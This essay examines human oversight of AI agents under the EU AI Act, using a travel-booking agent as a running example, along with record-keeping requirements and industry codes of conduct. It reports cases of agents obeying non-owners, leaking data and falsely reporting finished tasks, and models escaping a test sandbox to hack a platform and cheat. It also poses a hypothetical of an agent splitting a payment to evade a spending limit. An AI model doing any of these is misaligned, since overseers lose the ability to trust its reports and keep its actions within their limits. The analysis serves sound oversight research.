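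An agenda has no effect unless changing it changes the agent's behaviour. Training can make the model more responsive to the agenda, and technical controls can block forbidden actions even if the model attempts them. The researchers set three further requirements for the system and match them to the abilities Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to have.

| Requirement | What it means for the booking agent | Matching ability in Article 14 |
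|---|---|---|
| Articulability | The user can express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules | Interpret the output correctly |
| Inspectability | She can find patterns across many steps, in a form she has time to read | Understand and monitor the system, and spot anomalies |
| Modifiability | Her changes take effect before the next trip, without retraining the model | Override or reverse the output, or stop the system |

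Inspectability fits Article 14 well. Articulability is a weaker match, because the user's ability to express her wishes doesn't by itself help her interpret what the agent produces. The comparison also leaves out automation bias, which Article 14 lists separately. After 20 successful trips, the user may well skim the record of the next one.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't apply to a travel agent like this one, but it could apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, while the deployer would normally write the agenda. The researchers suggest that writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, and that the provider would have to design the system to allow this. They leave open whether an agenda could change a system so much that the deployer legally becomes its provider.

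They doubt that current agents meet the three requirements. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to test them for weaknesses and recorded 11 kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported finishing tasks when they hadn't. The researchers argue that if high-risk agents can't meet the requirements, organisations should delay using them. A list of failures shows what can go wrong but not how often, so it is rather weak support for a general delay. Even so, false reports of success are a serious problem for any method that relies on inspecting an agent's work afterwards.

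### Who has to answer for the agent

On this account, the person who sets the limits must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. The researchers call this "strict moral answerability". The people affected can demand reasons from her, but that doesn't mean she deserves blame. If the agent books a hotel with steps at the entrance, the colleague who uses a wheelchair can ask the user to explain. The user can be blamed only if she can neither justify the booking nor offer a good excuse.

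The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people aren't answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, for example because they couldn't have foreseen it. Kiener replies that they had an opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. An agent's user can take such precautions by writing and revising the agenda.

The provider is answerable if the user set sensible limits and the system didn't follow them. Suppose the agent spends €2,100, which is €600 over the user's limit, because a payment control failed. The provider and the user can both be fully answerable, because one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce the other's. The account doesn't settle the separate question of who pays the extra €600.

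The distinction between answering and taking the blame may not hold in an ordinary office, where someone who has to explain an expensive mistake often gets blamed for it. That person could become another example of Elish's "moral crumple zone", especially if they can't find out why the agent acted as it did. The account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and doesn't yet extend to supervision by an organisation, several people sharing the job, or agents that negotiate with each other. This is a large gap because most deployers under the AI Act are organisations.

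### Is this only system design?

Every design choice limits what a system does later, so anticipatory oversight can look like ordinary system design under another name. Baum and Laux answered this objection in their earlier paper on the causal roles people play. They count limits set in advance as a form of human control if three things are true together:

- the limits apply to a system in operation;
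- they address a particular use, not the system's behaviour in general;
- a person can revise them after seeing what the system does.

A choice about how a system behaves counts as oversight only if someone can revisit it. A car may brake in an emergency too quickly for a person to intervene, but someone who can adjust the sensitivity of the braking still has some control over it, much as a ship's crew can limit when an automatic gun may fire.

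The reply is convincing for a user who revises her agent's budget after each trip, but less so for the many people who will probably accept the default settings on the first day and never open them again. Because they could revise the limits, they would seem to pass the test without overseeing anything. The later paper is stricter because it requires people to inspect and revise in practice, not just as a formality.

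Its four researchers accept that written agendas and regular inspections can still become "oversight theatre". They think their requirements make this easier to recognise but don't prevent it. They also want organisations to treat time for inspection as essential, which would be expensive for an employer that bought agents to save staff time.

### What the records must show

The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in the cases of three drivers partly because the company couldn't show what its reviewers had done. Companies that use agents could easily end up in the same position despite keeping far more records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can use it to show that oversight was possible.

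Suppose the booking agent's log records that it paid €412 at 14:03 and had permission to do so. To show whether the user could have stopped the payment, the log must also record who had the authority to intervene at that moment and whether they had enough time to do so. If the request appeared on the user's phone for two seconds, she had the authority to stop the payment but no real chance to use it.

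Janssen's general rule is that a record must classify events in the terms the law uses and show the relationship between events on which the answer depends. In one of his examples, one agent at a company reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk, both with permission. The company has a problem only if information from the documents reached the desk, and even a tamper-proof list of separate actions can't show that. The record must mark the documents as confidential and trace what happened to the information in them.

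Under the AI Act, a simple log might therefore satisfy part of the duty to record events but provide no evidence that a person could have intervened. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular format. He says his rule is necessary but not sufficient, because a record can be incomplete or false, and even a perfect one might show that the overseer had ten minutes to act and did nothing. The rule doesn't cover broader judgments such as whether a system is fair.

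Janssen's rule is close to being true by definition, since nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the relevant facts. Its practical value depends on how often real logs lack those facts. Janssen plans to test this by giving three groups of experts the same cases with different records: a simple log, a log that links related events, and a linked log that also includes the legal categories. If the group with the simple log does as well as the group with the legal categories on questions about how events relate, he accepts that his rule is false or trivial in this setting. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

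### What industry proposes

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and asked the public to comment. The 37-page document will guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

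Under such a code, if the Lisbon trip can't be done for €1,500, the agent should report that it failed rather than charge part of the cost to a second card to get around the limit. This is a good rule, but it protects the user only if the model follows it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when models don't follow such rules. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

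An obedient model can also misunderstand what someone wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses files. OpenAI accepts that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. The spec also separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. This matters for approvals, because a confirmation step that a developer can turn off protects users only while it stays on.

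Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model, so that they don't depend on its cooperation. He compares advanced models to employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. Companies can use models to check other models, but he warns that this may leave them with "nested black boxes". Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that one of his seven rules for companies is that an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task.

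A stop button is more useful for an agent that works for hours than for one that finishes in four minutes, before the user has noticed a problem. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for instance by leaving the user with two flights booked and no hotel. The AI Act's wording, that a system should halt "in a safe state", is therefore better than only saying that it should stop.

Nadella's approach gives much of the work to the companies that use AI. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* already requires customers to put strong technical controls on the actions their applications take, including autonomous ones. This suits Microsoft, which sells security software as well as AI, but it is also reasonable, since a company that gives an agent a payment card is best placed to limit what the card can buy.

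The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, turns this approach into a document called an authorisation profile, which an organisation completes for each use of an agent. The profile names the people responsible, sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and lists the consequential actions that need a checkpoint. Irreversible actions get stricter limits.

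The profile distinguishes autonomy, which is how freely the agent chooses its steps, from authority, which is what it has permission to do. The booking agent could have a lot of autonomy to search for hotels but no authority to pay for one. Laws whose only test is whether a human was involved tend to omit this distinction, although applying it is often the easiest way to make an agent safer.

The playbook also covers agents that call on other agents. An agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have, so if the booking agent may spend €1,500 and calls a hotel agent with a limit of €5,000, the lower limit applies. This covers one situation that the philosophical account leaves out, but it doesn't settle what happens when agents from two organisations interact under conflicting rules, which the World Economic Forum describes as an emerging problem.

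The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals. It recommends reserving them for consequential actions, rotating approvers, and testing approvers with cases where the right answer is known. Wang (2026), who helped develop the profile, argues in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* that the profile sets out what an agent may do but leaves a person to decide whether to trust the agent with a particular decision.

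These proposals, like industry's during the AI Act negotiations, mainly concern control inside the organisation that runs the agent. The philosophical account also gives people outside the organisation, such as the student who never got a meeting, the power to demand an explanation. This is closer to what the EDRi coalition wanted from the Act, though a moral claim to an explanation is much weaker than the legal rights the coalition sought.

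### Booking, paying and cancelling

For the Lisbon trip, the most useful question about each step is whether the user could undo it, and at what cost.

| Step | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Search and compare prices | No approval, but a list of permitted websites |
| Share passport details | A limit: only with the airline she has chosen |
| Reserve a refundable hotel | A limit on price, and a reminder before free cancellation ends |
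| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Her approval, after she sees the names, dates, total price and refund terms |
| Cancel a booking | Her approval, unless cancellation is free and the agent has already confirmed a suitable replacement |

Cancelling a booking deserves more caution than it usually gets. It can be the hardest step to reverse, even though it looks like a way to undo a mistake, because the airline may have sold the last cheap seats by the time she wants them back.

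Reversible steps can also add up. If the agent reserves three hotels to keep her options open, she can cancel each one until Friday evening, but on Saturday she may owe money for all three. She therefore needs to limit the number of open reservations as well as the price of each.

Spending works the same way. A limit of €300 per payment would still let the agent spend €3,000 in ten payments, twice her budget. A total limit of €1,500 prevents this and works best if the card issuer enforces it, because the agent then can't exceed it by misunderstanding or ignoring an instruction.

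She also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer. For a refundable hotel, the agent could go ahead unless she objects within ten minutes. If she is asleep, she can cancel in the morning. For a non-refundable ticket, silence should mean no, even if the fare goes up overnight. This would leave her with perhaps three approvals instead of 200, and she could give each a full minute.

If she presses stop, the agent should make no new bookings or payments. It should then show her what it has paid for, what she can still get back and by when, because she could otherwise lose the refund on a hotel she no longer needs.

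She should also review the result after the trip. She might find that the agent chose a 6 a.m. flight to save €30. The flight was within her limits, and she approved the ticket without noticing the time. Before the next trip, she can tell the agent not to book anything that leaves before 8 a.m.
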